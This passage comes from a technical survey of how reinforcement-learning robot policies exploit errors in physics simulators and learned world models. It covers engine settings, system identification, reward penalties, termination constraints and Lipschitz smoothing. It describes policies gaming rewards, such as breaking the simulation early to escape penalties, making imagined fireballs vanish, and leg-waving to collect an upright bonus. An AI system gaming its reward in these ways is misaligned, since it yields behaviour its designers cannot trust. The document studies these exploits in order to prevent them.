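Simulators that run on graphics cards also need a fixed amount of memory for contacts. Isaac Lab's *Solver Transitioning* warns that simulations using the Newton engine can miss contacts if this buffer is too small. A robot with tangled limbs may create many more contacts than a walking one, so if the engineer sizes the buffer for walking, a policy could cause the simulator to miss some contacts by tangling the robot's limbs. Nobody appears to have documented this exploit. A larger buffer would prevent it but slow the simulation somewhat.

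### Friction and slip

MuJoCo's friction pyramid lies inside the round cone, so it never allows more friction than Coulomb's law, and its friction limit is up to 29% too low along the diagonals. The round cone removes this directional error, but the pyramid is sometimes faster and more robust.

Lowering the friction of the robot's feet may have no effect, because MuJoCo uses the larger of the two touching surfaces' coefficients unless one surface has a higher priority. A foot set to 0.4 on a floor set to 1.0 gets a coefficient of 1.0. The engineer has to lower both values or give the foot a higher priority.

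To stop objects from creeping, MuJoCo's developers recommend the round friction cone, a high ratio of friction stiffness to normal stiffness (called impratio) and a very small tolerance. If that is not enough, a correction pass called Noslip recalculates the friction forces as if friction were rigid. This usually stops the creep, but the resulting forces no longer solve a well-defined physical problem. The developers have also seen Noslip cause instability when many contacts interact, so using it can replace slow, predictable creep with a rare error that is harder to predict.

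### Offsets and collision shapes

Physics engines can start handling a contact before two surfaces touch. PhysX creates a contact between two shapes when the gap between them is smaller than the sum of their contact offsets, and the shapes come to rest at a distance equal to the sum of their rest offsets. A larger contact offset lets the engine detect contacts between fast bodies before they overlap, but it gives the solver more contacts to process, and a badly chosen collision threshold can produce false contacts.

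The rest offset needs more care. *Simulation Tuning*, a guide to the older Isaac Gym simulator, gives defaults of 20 mm for the contact offset and 10 mm for the rest offset. Two shapes with that rest offset would settle 20 mm apart, so a gripper could hold an object across a visible gap. A rest offset close to zero avoids this. MuJoCo's "margin" similarly enlarges a shape in contact force calculations. A negative margin shrinks the shape, which makes grasping harder but also lets the robot squeeze through narrower openings.

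Collision shapes may differ from what the engineer sees on screen. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that the engine wraps hollow or dented meshes in convex hulls before passing them to MuJoCo, which changes where contact occurs. Splitting an object into convex pieces restores its hollows but requires more contact tests. Thickening a wall takes less computation and makes it harder for objects to pass through. The 30 mm ball that could pass through a 10 mm wall at 8 m/s with a 5 ms step would need to travel at 26 m/s to pass through a 100 mm wall.

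### Caps on speed and force

A cap on depenetration velocity limits how far an overlap can throw a body. Unity's *Rigidbody.maxDepenetrationVelocity* documentation page recommends a cap to make bodies separate more smoothly. Lowering the cap from 1 m/s to 0.3 m/s reduces the maximum height of an upward throw from 5 cm to 5 mm.

Very low caps can create their own errors. *Rigid Body Collision Penetration Issue in Isaac Sim*, a user's report on NVIDIA's forum, describes a cracker box that stayed balanced on an edge or corner after a collision. The user had capped depenetration at 0.01 m/s, so a 20 mm overlap would take two seconds to clear. But other settings could also explain the balancing. The user had capped rotation at 100, which is in degrees per second according to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg*. A box 21 cm tall and 6 cm thick that topples from its edge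 should reach about 570 degrees per second before it lands flat, so this cap could have slowed its fall. The user's settings also put the box to sleep at low speeds and limited the impulse at each contact, so the cause is unclear from the report.

A speed cap can even help a policy exploit the simulator. The user's box could not move faster than 5 m/s. A robot that falls 2 m should land at 6.3 m/s. Under the same cap, it would land at 5 m/s, with 36% less energy. The cap stops the engine from throwing objects across the room, but it also makes long falls look safe. Engineers can avoid this by setting the cap well above any speed the task should produce.

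Limits on contact impulse carry a similar risk. Bora's 69 kg humanoid needs about 3.4 N·s of support from the floor in every 5 ms step. If it stands on one foot with four contact points, each point supplies about 0.85 N·s. A cap of 1 N·s per contact, the value in the forum report, would allow enough support for standing still. But in a landing at twice body weight, the floor could not push back hard enough and the foot would sink into it.

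Motor torque limits have a firmer physical basis if they apply in the right place. MuJoCo can limit the command, the actuator's output or the total torque at the joint. Limiting the command is enough for a simple torque motor. A position controller's command is a target angle, so the engineer also has to limit the output. If several simulated actuators drive a joint that has a single real motor, the limit belongs at the joint.

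### Ending episodes in invalid states

An episode should end when the simulated state becomes physically impossible, for example when a joint angle is no longer a finite number or a motor spins faster than its supply voltage allows. Otherwise the policy may keep collecting reward after the simulation has broken down. Kadian and colleagues ended episodes after 40 collisions, partly to protect the robot and partly because a robot that exceeded that number was usually stuck.

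Ending the episode when the simulation breaks can give the policy an incentive to break it. Suppose a policy that performs badly loses 0.1 points per step in an episode of 1,000 steps. If it breaks the simulation on the first step, it loses 0.1 points instead of 100, so training will favour breaking it. A penalty larger than the most the policy could still lose removes this incentive. Engineers can also discard the broken episode, so that the policy is neither rewarded nor punished for it.

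### The price in training time

When strict settings are combined, their computational demands multiply. An engine that runs four physics steps per command, with eight solver iterations per step, performs 32 iterations in total. Halving the time step and doubling the iterations per step raises this to 8 × 16 = 128, four times as many. Over the 660 million policy steps of Bora's humanoid, the total would rise from 21 billion iterations to 84 billion.

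Training time grows less than that, because the solver is only part of the work. A ten-hour run might spend four hours on contact solving, three on the rest of the physics and three on the policy network. If the strict settings make contact solving take four times as long and the rest of the physics twice as long, the run takes 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 hours. An engineer who has only ten hours can then train the policy on only 40% as much experience. A solver that stops at a tolerance takes less time than this estimate, because it uses extra iterations only on the steps that need them.

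Using fast settings for most of the training and strict ones at the end would take much less time. With nine tenths of the training on fast settings, the example takes 9 + 2.5 = 11.5 hours. MuJoCo's contact override supports such schedules. It lets users make contacts act from a distance early in an optimization, which helps the optimizer find a solution, and then reduce the effect to make the result realistic. MuJoCo's developers report that this can help an optimizer avoid poor local solutions, but they describe it for optimal control and state estimation. The evidence does not extend to exploits in reinforcement learning, where a policy that has spent most of its training on a jittering gait may not learn to walk in the last tenth.

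Strict settings add much less compute to testing than to training, because a test needs only a few episodes. Kadian and colleagues ran their simulated tests in under a minute, and changing one setting in those tests produced the entire rise in correlation.

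## Fitting the simulator to measurements from the real robot

Careful engine settings cannot correct a wrong mass or a missing friction torque, because those values depend on the robot. Engineers estimate them by system identification, as PACE does for a robot's joints: they adjust the simulator's parameters until a replay of the recorded commands reproduces the real motion. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, write the task as

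θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ_t ‖ f(s_t, a_t; θ) − s_{t+1} ‖².

Here θ is the list of unknown parameters, s_t and a_t are the recorded state and command at step t, and f is the state the simulator reaches one step later. The best θ gives the smallest total squared error. Shin and colleagues search for it with CMA-ES, an algorithm that simulates a batch of candidate parameter sets and then draws the next batch near the ones that fit best.

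### Why wrong parameters can fit perfectly

A small error on the recording does not prove that the parameters are right. Take a cart with mass m and damping c, which obeys

m × acceleration + c × speed = force.

Suppose the cart's speed grows exponentially in the recording, so that its acceleration is always twice its speed. The equation becomes force = (2m + c) × speed, and the recording determines only the sum 2m + c. If the real cart has m = 1 kg and c = 1 N·s/m, a simulated cart with 1.25 kg and 0.5 N·s/m reproduces the recording exactly. But under a constant push of 1 N, the real cart levels off at 1 m/s and the simulated one at 2 m/s. A policy rewarded for speed would learn to rely on a top speed that the real cart cannot reach.

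Shin and colleagues calculate how an error in one parameter spreads to another. In their example, each time step moves a mass by θu − φv, where u is the push, v is the speed and φ is the damping. On average,

error in θ = error in φ × Σuv / Σu².

The error does not spread if pushes and speeds are uncorrelated over the recording. One test compared a sustained push with one that alternated between strong and weak phases. Both recordings could be fitted to near the noise level, but the fit from the sustained push had large parameter errors and predicted a new trajectory much less accurately.

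Their method therefore designs movements so that, for at least part of the recording, each parameter has an effect that the others cannot reproduce. On a simulated Unitree Go2 with 50 unknown parameters, the average error in the parameter estimates was 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for an earlier method that sought the most informative motion overall. Policies retrained with the fitted values fell in 0.7% of episodes in the target simulation, while policies trained with the nominal values fell in 22%. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, fitting to the designed movements reduced prediction error on new recordings by 14%, compared with 12% for fitting to ordinary movements. The team reports only limited improvement in controlling the real robot. Engineers often randomize parameters around the fitted values to cover the remaining error.

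### Matching distributions on Spot

Small errors accumulate over a long replay, so the simulated robot drifts from the recording even when the parameters are nearly right. Restarting the simulator from each recorded state avoids the drift, but a legged robot's sensors do not directly measure everything the simulator needs, such as the height of the body. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, avoided both problems on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot by comparing the distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and commands from the simulated and real robots, ignoring when each value occurred.

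One of their two measures is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. For two equally long lists of a single quantity, it is the average gap after sorting:

W = (1/n) Σ |x_(i) − y_(i)|.

If the real knee passes through 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated one through 12, 22 and 32, the distance between their sorted angles is 2 degrees. Sorting discards the timing, so a simulated knee that passed through 30, 20 and 10 degrees would match the real one perfectly. Comparing joint velocities as well catches this error, but different motions can still have the same distributions of angles and velocities.

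Miller and colleagues ran a first policy on Spot and used the recordings to fit eight parameters: two for joint friction and six for how the available torque falls with speed. With a policy retrained using these values, Spot ran at 5.2 m/s, compared with about 3.7 m/s with the first policy and 1.6 m/s with its default controller. In the first runs, the motors delivered less torque than expected, so the original simulator probably overstated the torque they could produce. But they also adjusted the reward weights slightly between the two policies and did not test for exploitation, so the result shows only better transfer. The fitted model still left out limits on power distribution, and the real robot swung its legs too slowly with both policies.

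### Learned corrections to the engine

Tuning cannot remove an error that no parameter controls. Engineers can instead train a network g to correct the engine's predictions, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) writes as

f_real(s, a) ≈ f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a).

Actuator networks learn only the motor's part of the dynamics. *SimGAN* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the engine's equations but uses a network to change both contact and motor parameters according to the robot's state. A simulated motor can then weaken at high speed, and a hard floor can behave like a mattress. A second network learns to distinguish simulated trajectories from recorded ones, and reinforcement learning trains the first network to make the two indistinguishable.

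Jiang and Tan (2021), in *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, report that less than ten minutes of data from a simulated soft floor produced a much better walking policy. They used a second simulation in place of the real robot because they had little access to robots in 2020. The learned simulator may violate energy conservation once its parameters vary, although Jiang and Tan write that the engine's equations make it obey such laws. If the learned floor is softer while a foot sinks than while it rises, the floor returns more energy at every step than it absorbed.

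*CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) corrected only collisions and tested the result on hardware. The researchers trained a small network on 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo, then adjusted it with ten real ones, in which a robot arm struck a block. In the combined simulator, the network computes the velocities after each collision and MuJoCo simulates everything else. For a half-cylinder, the network predicted 76% of new real collisions to within 10%, compared with 64% for MuJoCo with fitted parameters. A network trained on the ten real collisions alone predicted 42%.

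The team then trained policies to push the half-cylinder along a marked route with repeated strikes. They tested three routes of increasing difficulty, with ten real runs on each. The policy trained in the corrected simulator completed 8, 5 and 5 runs, and the policy trained in MuJoCo completed 4, 2 and 1. The team did not examine whether the MuJoCo policy had exploited collision errors. The policies chose only where and how fast to strike, so they had less freedom to find such errors than a policy controlling a walking robot has. For square and triangular blocks, the correction raised prediction accuracy by only five percentage points, and errors in the blocks' final orientation remained large.

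### Keeping the policy near one demonstration

In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) fitted the simulator's contacts and rewarded the policy for staying close to the contacts they had observed. Their robot arm had to insert a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. They recorded one real demonstration with a depth camera, modelled each object as a cluster of small spheres, and moved the spheres until a replay in MuJoCo reproduced the block's motion. The replay also showed the order of contacts: gripper and block, then block and box, then block and the inside of the hole.

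The main term of the reward is

exp(−largest distance / σ),

where the distances are between parts that should be touching and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. Using the largest distance prevents the policy from making the easy contacts and neglecting the others. The team tested four versions on the real arm, all with the same policy for picking up and aligning the block.

| Contact shapes | Reward | Real insertions out of 20 |
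|---|---|---|
| Fitted | Demonstrated contacts | 16 |
| Fitted | Hand-designed | 10 |
| Not fitted | Demonstrated contacts | 4 |
| Not fitted | Hand-designed (unconstrained baseline) | 6 |

The contact reward helped only when the shapes were right. Twenty trials are enough to distinguish 16 successes from 6, but the difference between 16 and 10 could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues say their method prevents policies from exploiting unrealistic contacts, but they measured insertions, and a block could jam on the rim either because the policy learned an exploit or because of an ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the real robot. The fit was also approximate. It reduced the average error in the block's position from 13.1 to 9.1 mm, which is still several times the 2 mm clearance, although the team argues that the contact between block and hole matters more.

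During training, the team saved computation by keeping only 78 of the 512 spheres solid, the ones that had touched something in the demonstration. The policy receives a penalty for passing through the others, and a deep overlap ends the episode. If the penalty is too small, the policy could gain reward by moving through a solid object. But with all the spheres solid and 512 or more parallel simulations, the contact buffer overflowed, the engine dropped contacts, and training failed in all three runs.

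### Where the recordings run out

Training drives the policy towards motions that are missing from the robot's recordings, such as the robotic fish's fast flutter. A correctly measured mass is still correct in a new motion, but a neural network can predict almost anything outside its data. The problem is therefore worst in learned simulators, where a network replaces the physics engine entirely.

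Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described an early case in *World Models*. They trained a network on 10,000 games of random play to imitate a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive, for up to 2,100 time steps. A controller trained inside the network learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller also had access to the network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

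Ha and Schmidhuber then made the network's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the network | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so the simulated score reflects a broken model more than a clever exploit. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn.

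#### The ANYmal audit

In an audit finished in November 2026, Singh found the same problem in a walking robot. The audit covered the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts the motion of the ANYmal D quadruped. The developers had released a trained network and a recording from a physics simulator, in which the robot trots on flat ground for 200 seconds (10,000 rows) and never falls. Singh trained new networks on this data, trained policies inside three of them, and tested the policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot.

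Inside the networks, the policies earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 points, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' network, and at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. In the physics engine, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes, while the policy trained in the developers' network fell in 10%.

Singh attributes the failure largely to the data, because a network trained without falls has no examples of them to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the new networks predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own policy.

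The missing falls cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy trained in the developers' network could walk even though that network also failed to predict all eight of the policy's falls. Singh used no hardware, and an inaccurate test model could have made walking harder, but the test model still allowed walking, since the developers' own policy fell in only one of 80 episodes in it.

Exploiting a learned model does not always ruin a policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that some robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model, yet the policies often still worked well on the real robot. The paper also warns that small errors in depth or contact can raise the success rate in the model while lowering it in reality.

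### Penalties, failures and repeated measurement

One remedy is to penalize the policy for entering states that the network does not know. Several predictors learn from the same data, and the reward falls when they disagree:

penalized reward = reward − λ × disagreement,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Singh rebuilt the ANYmal network with five predictors, but the penalty alone was not enough. One policy stood still, and another fell in every episode. In the developers' network, disagreement was good at ranking errors but badly understated their size, by a factor of 6.6 one step ahead and 31 at 100 steps. No single λ can correct both.

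The penalty can also bring back the incentive to end episodes early. Singh trained another network on six million steps of simulated motion, including noisy and random movements and policies that fell. A policy trained inside this network learned to end each episode after one step, because the penalties for walking exceeded the rewards. Singh later found mistakes in how the network had been trained, so the result does not show that broader data cannot help. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a related remedy that reduces the influence of badly predicted stretches of motion on the reward and the policy update.

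Recording the real robot as it attempts the exploit gives the network the data it lacks. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and in the learned model the box teleported into its grasp. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot, recorded its failed attempts and retrained the model on them, which corrected the errors that the policy had exploited.

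*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) turns this into a repeated cycle: train a policy, run it on hardware, refit the simulator to the recordings, and retrain until the simulated and real motions are close. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a similar cycle for harder tasks, and Miller and colleagues completed one round on Spot. Each round collects data from the states the latest policy reaches, but it requires running a possibly unsafe policy on a real robot. The retrained policy may also exploit a different simulator error that the last recording did not cover.

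Refitting can also make a learned simulator worse for training, as it did for most of Singh's 18 fine-tuned copies. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates to the developers' network were enough that policies trained in it no longer walked. Running a trusted walking policy inside each copy was a better check than measuring short-range error. How well that policy followed its speed commands was a good guide to whether newly trained policies would walk. But all the networks tested came from the same original, so the check may only have measured how far each had moved from it.

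## Physical penalties and constraints in the reward for walking robots

Better engine settings and fitted parameters reduce the errors in a simulator. Engineers can also make the remaining errors unprofitable by charging the policy for the violent or wasteful motion that most exploits need. The usual reward for a walking robot is

r = task terms − Σ w_i c_i,

where the task terms pay the robot for following a commanded velocity, each c_i is a physical quantity such as torque squared, and w_i is its weight.

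| Penalized quantity | Real cost | Exploit it can make unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Torque squared | Heat in the motors | Holding joints at full torque |
| Mechanical power (torque × joint speed) | Battery energy | Full torque at speeds where a real motor has none left |
| Joint acceleration squared | Wear on gears and links | Twitching to gain energy from the integrator |
| Change of command squared | Motor vibration | Bang-bang switching |
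| Speed of feet on the ground | Worn soles, lost grip | Skating on friction that the real floor lacks |
| Impact force above a threshold | Damaged feet and gearboxes | Stamping so that the overlap correction throws the robot up |
| Contacts of knees, shins or body | Broken parts | Clapping or wedging limbs together |
| Joint angle beyond its limit | Hitting the end stop | Bouncing off a springy simulated stop |

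Papers usually justify these terms by smoothness or safety. The last column is an inference from how the exploits work.

### Two rewards, five years apart

Many later rewards follow the pattern of Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the ANYmal quadruped with nine terms. The main one is

exp(−|commanded velocity − actual velocity|² / 0.25),

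which is 1 for perfect tracking and falls to 0.37 at an error of 0.5 m/s. A current humanoid reward comes from Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, who trained the Unitree G1. They took most of the motor penalties out of the reward and turned them into limits.

| Term | ANYmal, 2021 | Unitree G1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking horizontal velocity | +1 | +1.5 |
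| Tracking turning speed | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Unwanted linear motion of the body | −4 | −2.0 |
| Unwanted rotation of the body | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.001 | Limit: 600 rad/s² (legs), 20 (arms) |
| Joint speed | −0.001 | Limit: 10 rad/s (legs), 1.5 (arms) |
| Joint torque | −0.00002 | Limit: 20 N·m (legs), 4 (arms) |
| Change of command | −0.25 | Limit: 20 rad/s (legs), 5 (arms) |
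| Collisions | −0.001 each | Not among the key terms |
| Lifting the feet | +2 (time in the air) | +1.0 (clearance) |
| Sliding feet | None | −0.2 |
| Wrong body height | None | −10 |
| Deviation from the default pose | None | −1.0 |

The 2021 weights apply per second of simulated time, and their units are worth checking before reuse. A joint that swings 0.3 rad either way twice a second has a mean squared acceleration of about 1,100 rad²/s⁴. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty for that one joint would be 1.1 per second, more than the robot can earn for perfect velocity tracking. The printed weight is therefore probably either meant for scaled units or wrong.

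Rudin and colleagues found that their policies always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low until the team tuned the reward weights. The tuned policy walked up and down stairs on the real ANYmal. It had also trained with a learned actuator model, randomized friction and random pushes, so the hardware result does not show how much the penalties contributed.

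### How large a weight has to be

Suppose an exploit earns g more reward per second than honest walking and adds c to the penalized quantity. It stops paying when

w > g / c.

The same weight also makes legitimate fast motion more expensive. If running earns b more than walking and adds c_run to the penalized quantity, the policy will run only while w < b / c_run. A weight that stops the exploit and still allows running exists only if

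g / c < b / c_run.

The next table gives the joint acceleration penalty for four motions, assuming that all 12 joints of a quadruped follow a sine wave.

| Motion | Swing of each joint | Frequency | Sum of mean squared accelerations (rad²/s⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | ±0.3 rad | 2 Hz | 13,000 |
| Running | ±0.5 rad | 4 Hz | 598,000 |
| Fast jitter | ±2 degrees | 20 Hz | 1,823,000 |
| Slow flutter | ±2 degrees | 8 Hz | 47,000 |

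If the fast jitter yields 0.5 per second more reward than walking, a penalty weight of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ cancels the gain. At that weight, the penalty for running is only 0.16 per second higher than for walking, which a tracking reward can easily offset. If the slow flutter yields the same 0.5, the weight has to be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The penalty for running would then be 8.8 per second higher than for walking, and the policy would never run. An acceleration penalty therefore works well only against exploits with much higher accelerations than the fastest motion the task needs.

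Even a well-chosen weight may stop working well when the simulator settings change. Fu and colleagues saw joint acceleration rise nearly fivefold with a longer physics step. At the same weight, that rise would make a penalty on squared acceleration about 25 times as large.

A penalty can also be too small to matter beside a bonus for staying upright. Fu and colleagues tested a humanoid reward written by Eureka, a system in which a language model designs rewards. The resulting policy collected the bonus by waving its legs on the spot, and ended each episode within 3 mm of where it started. An earlier checkpoint received a net 4.73 points per step with a bonus of 5, so its control penalties were only about 0.27. A real robot could do the same, so this is a faulty reward rather than a simulator exploit, but a penalty meant to deter an exploit must also outweigh the reward the exploit brings.

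Engineers find penalty weights by trial and error. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) give the example of a simulated quadruped that touched the ground with its body, slipped and did not trot. Raising the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 cut the contact measure from 0.21 to 0.02, but the average slip speed rose from 0.96 to 2.10 m/s. Setting the weight on slip to 10,000 then cut the slip speed to 0.05 m/s, but the velocity reward fell from 0.96 to 0.78. The team needed nine training runs to get an acceptable trot.

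Very dynamic skills are the most sensitive to these penalties. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports that a large penalty on changes in commands improved imitation of several recorded motions but stopped a simulated character from learning a backflip.

### Exploits that are smooth and cheap

A penalty deters an exploit only if its weight exceeds g/c, where g is the reward the exploit gains and c is the amount it adds to the penalized quantities. This threshold grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no weight stops an exploit that adds nothing to those quantities. For example, softened friction can let a robot creep towards its target while leaning on a crate. Its joints hardly move, so the penalties on power, acceleration and changes of command stay close to zero.

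Sometimes c is negative, and the penalty makes the exploit more attractive. If a simulated object sticks to an open hand, carrying it takes less torque than gripping it would, so a torque penalty encourages the exploit. An impact penalty likewise encourages sinking into a soft floor, which cushions the landing. Raising the weight on either penalty would strengthen the incentive.

An engineer can penalize simulator errors directly, for example by penalizing the depth of overlap between bodies. This works for errors that the engineer has anticipated and the physics engine measures. Ordinary penalties cover a wider range of exploits, but only those that need motion that is rough or uses a lot of energy.

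### Constraints as terminations

A limit in physical units is easier to choose than a weight, because the engineer can often read it from the motor's specification. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, enforce such limits by taking away future reward. At each step they compute

δ = max over i of p_i × min(violation_i / largest recent violation_i, 1),

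where p_i is the maximum termination probability for constraint i. The training algorithm then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot is not reset, so it can still learn how to recover from a violation.

This deterrent grows with the policy's expected future reward. Suppose a policy receives the same reward at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. Without violations, its discounted total is 99 times the reward for one step. If it violates a constraint at every step with δ = 0.25, the total is only 2.9 times that reward, so the exploit would have to yield 34 times as much reward per step to match the total without violations. If each violation is only a tenth of the largest recent one, δ is 0.025 and the exploit would have to yield only 3.6 times as much.

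The method requires rewards that are never negative. Otherwise, a policy could gain by deliberately violating a constraint, much as it can gain by breaking the simulation early.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the Solo-12 quadruped with more than 60 constraints. They set p = 1 for body collisions, knee collisions and excessive foot forces. For the others, including torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When every constraint had p = 1, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives any reward.

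The team tested policies from four training runs on the real robot, with ten attempts per obstacle. The policies crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body in 79% of attempts, and exceeded the 3 N·m torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also treated velocity tracking as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. The team measured transfer to hardware and compliance with the limits but did not look for simulator exploits.

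A limit has to be higher than the peaks of legitimate motion, and any motion below it goes unpenalized. Solo-12's limits were 800 rad/s² for joint acceleration and 16 rad/s for joint speed. The fast jitter in the table above peaks at about 550 rad/s² and 4.4 rad/s, so neither limit would stop it.

#### Separate limits for arms and legs

The G1 work by Panchal and colleagues extends CaT in two ways. It sets much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs, and it starts to take away reward at 70% of a limit. Between 70% and 100%, the termination probability is

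p × (1 − (1 − u)²), where u = (value / limit − 0.7) / 0.3.

With the leg limit of 600 rad/s² and p = 0.25, the fast jitter would have a termination probability of 0.23 at its peaks. Reducing the jitter from ±2 to ±1.5 degrees would lower its peak acceleration to 413 rad/s², just under the 420 rad/s² at which the penalty begins.

On the real G1, the new method cut the average change in upper-body commands from 0.25 to 0.10 rad/s, compared with a policy trained on ordinary smoothness penalties. Upper-body acceleration fell from 3.82 to 1.75 rad/s², while leg acceleration fell only from 11.4 to 10.7 rad/s². With the new method, the robot also carried a 1.2 kg load in its hand across all the test terrains without help, whereas an operator had to intervene with the baseline policy.

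The comparison with CaT is less informative, because Panchal and colleagues also applied the loose leg limits to the CaT policy's arms. In simulation, well-tuned smoothness penalties nearly matched the new method, with a tracking return of 36.0 against 35.0 and violations in at most 0.31% of steps. A policy with only a simple penalty on changes in command scored highest, at 39.0, but broke the limits in 5 to 8% of steps.

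### Constrained reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues put the limits into the optimization itself. Their method looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J whose expected cost J_k stays below a limit d_k for every constraint k. It does so by maximizing

J + Σ log(d_k − J_k) / t,

where t is a constant, set to 100. The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit. Its slope acts as a penalty weight of

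1 / (t × (d_k − J_k)),

which is 1 when the cost is 0.01 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.001 below. The engineer sets the limit, and the weight adjusts itself. A new policy usually violates several limits, where the logarithm does not exist, so the algorithm temporarily raises each violated limit to slightly above the current cost and lowers it as the policy improves.

The team kept three reward terms, for velocity tracking, torque and smooth commands, and replaced the rest with 11 constraints. They used the same set-up to train seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, six of them four-legged and one humanoid. Apart from limits that depend on body size and shape, they only had to adjust the weight on the torque term. In the trotting example, they needed three training runs with constraints to get the result that took nine with penalties. The team designed that comparison themselves,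 and a more experienced engineer might have found good penalty weights sooner.

Two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, walked outdoors on slopes, stairs and loose planks. In 25 minutes of recordings from Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all below the limit of 0.025.

These constraints apply to averages, which leaves room for brief or local exploits. For a quadruped, each joint outside its allowed speed range adds 1/12 to the cost. A single joint could therefore exceed its speed limit 30% of the time and keep the average cost within 0.025, as long as the other joints stayed within their ranges. A separate limit for each joint would be safer against an exploit that depends on one twitching ankle.

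### Smoothness built into the policy

Instead of limiting the robot's motion, an engineer can limit how sharply the policy reacts to its inputs. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some constant L satisfies

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L × |x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of inputs. With a small L, a slight change in the sensor readings cannot cause a large change in the command. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, encourage this by adding a penalty during training:

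E[ |∇_s log π(a | s)|² ],

where π(a | s) is the probability of command a in state s.

For a single command with random noise of fixed size σ around its mean, the penalty equals the squared slope of the mean divided by σ². Halving the slope cuts the penalty to a quarter, but so does doubling the noise. Engineers usually run the mean command on the robot, and doubling the noise doesn't make that command smoother, so they should watch the noise level too.

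The training algorithm can differentiate this penalty directly, and adding it to an existing program takes only a few lines of code. Chen and colleagues ran policies trained with it on four real humanoids: two Fourier GR1 models, the Berkeley Humanoid and the Unitree H1. *DAMP* (2026) also includes the penalty when training a humanoid to walk.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation this approach requires or to apply it more selectively. The gradient penalty requires second-order derivatives, as *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) notes. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, instead rescale the network's weights to limit how much each layer can amplify its input. They describe a problem close to exploitation, in which simulated motors with unlimited bandwidth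 let policies rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors cannot produce. Most versions apply the same bound to every input, but *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) proposes bounds that depend on the task.

A robot can still vibrate under a smooth policy. The Lipschitz bound limits how much commands change relative to changes in sensor readings, so if the foot and joints are already vibrating, the commands may vibrate too. In a simulated comparison by Panchal and colleagues, leg commands changed by an average of 8.75 rad/s with the Lipschitz penalty and 5.92 rad/s with ordinary smoothness penalties. They adapted the Lipschitz method themselves, and a larger Lipschitz weight might have narrowed the difference.

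### PhySA and the trouble with single runs

PhySA, a method by Fu and colleagues, adjusts penalty weights during training and keeps them separate from a reward for good-looking motion. Every 200,000 steps, a vision-language model scores the simulated humanoid's gait from a short clip. Every 2.5 million steps, a separate module checks the training logs and can change the physical penalties, for example by penalizing the movement of particular joints more heavily.

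Keeping the appearance score separate from the penalty module matters because all four vision-language models tested gave higher scores to jerkier motion, with an average correlation of 0.66. Using such a score to discourage jitter would therefore reward it. Training with the appearance score alone raised joint acceleration by 136%, while training with the penalty module alone lowered it by 30%.

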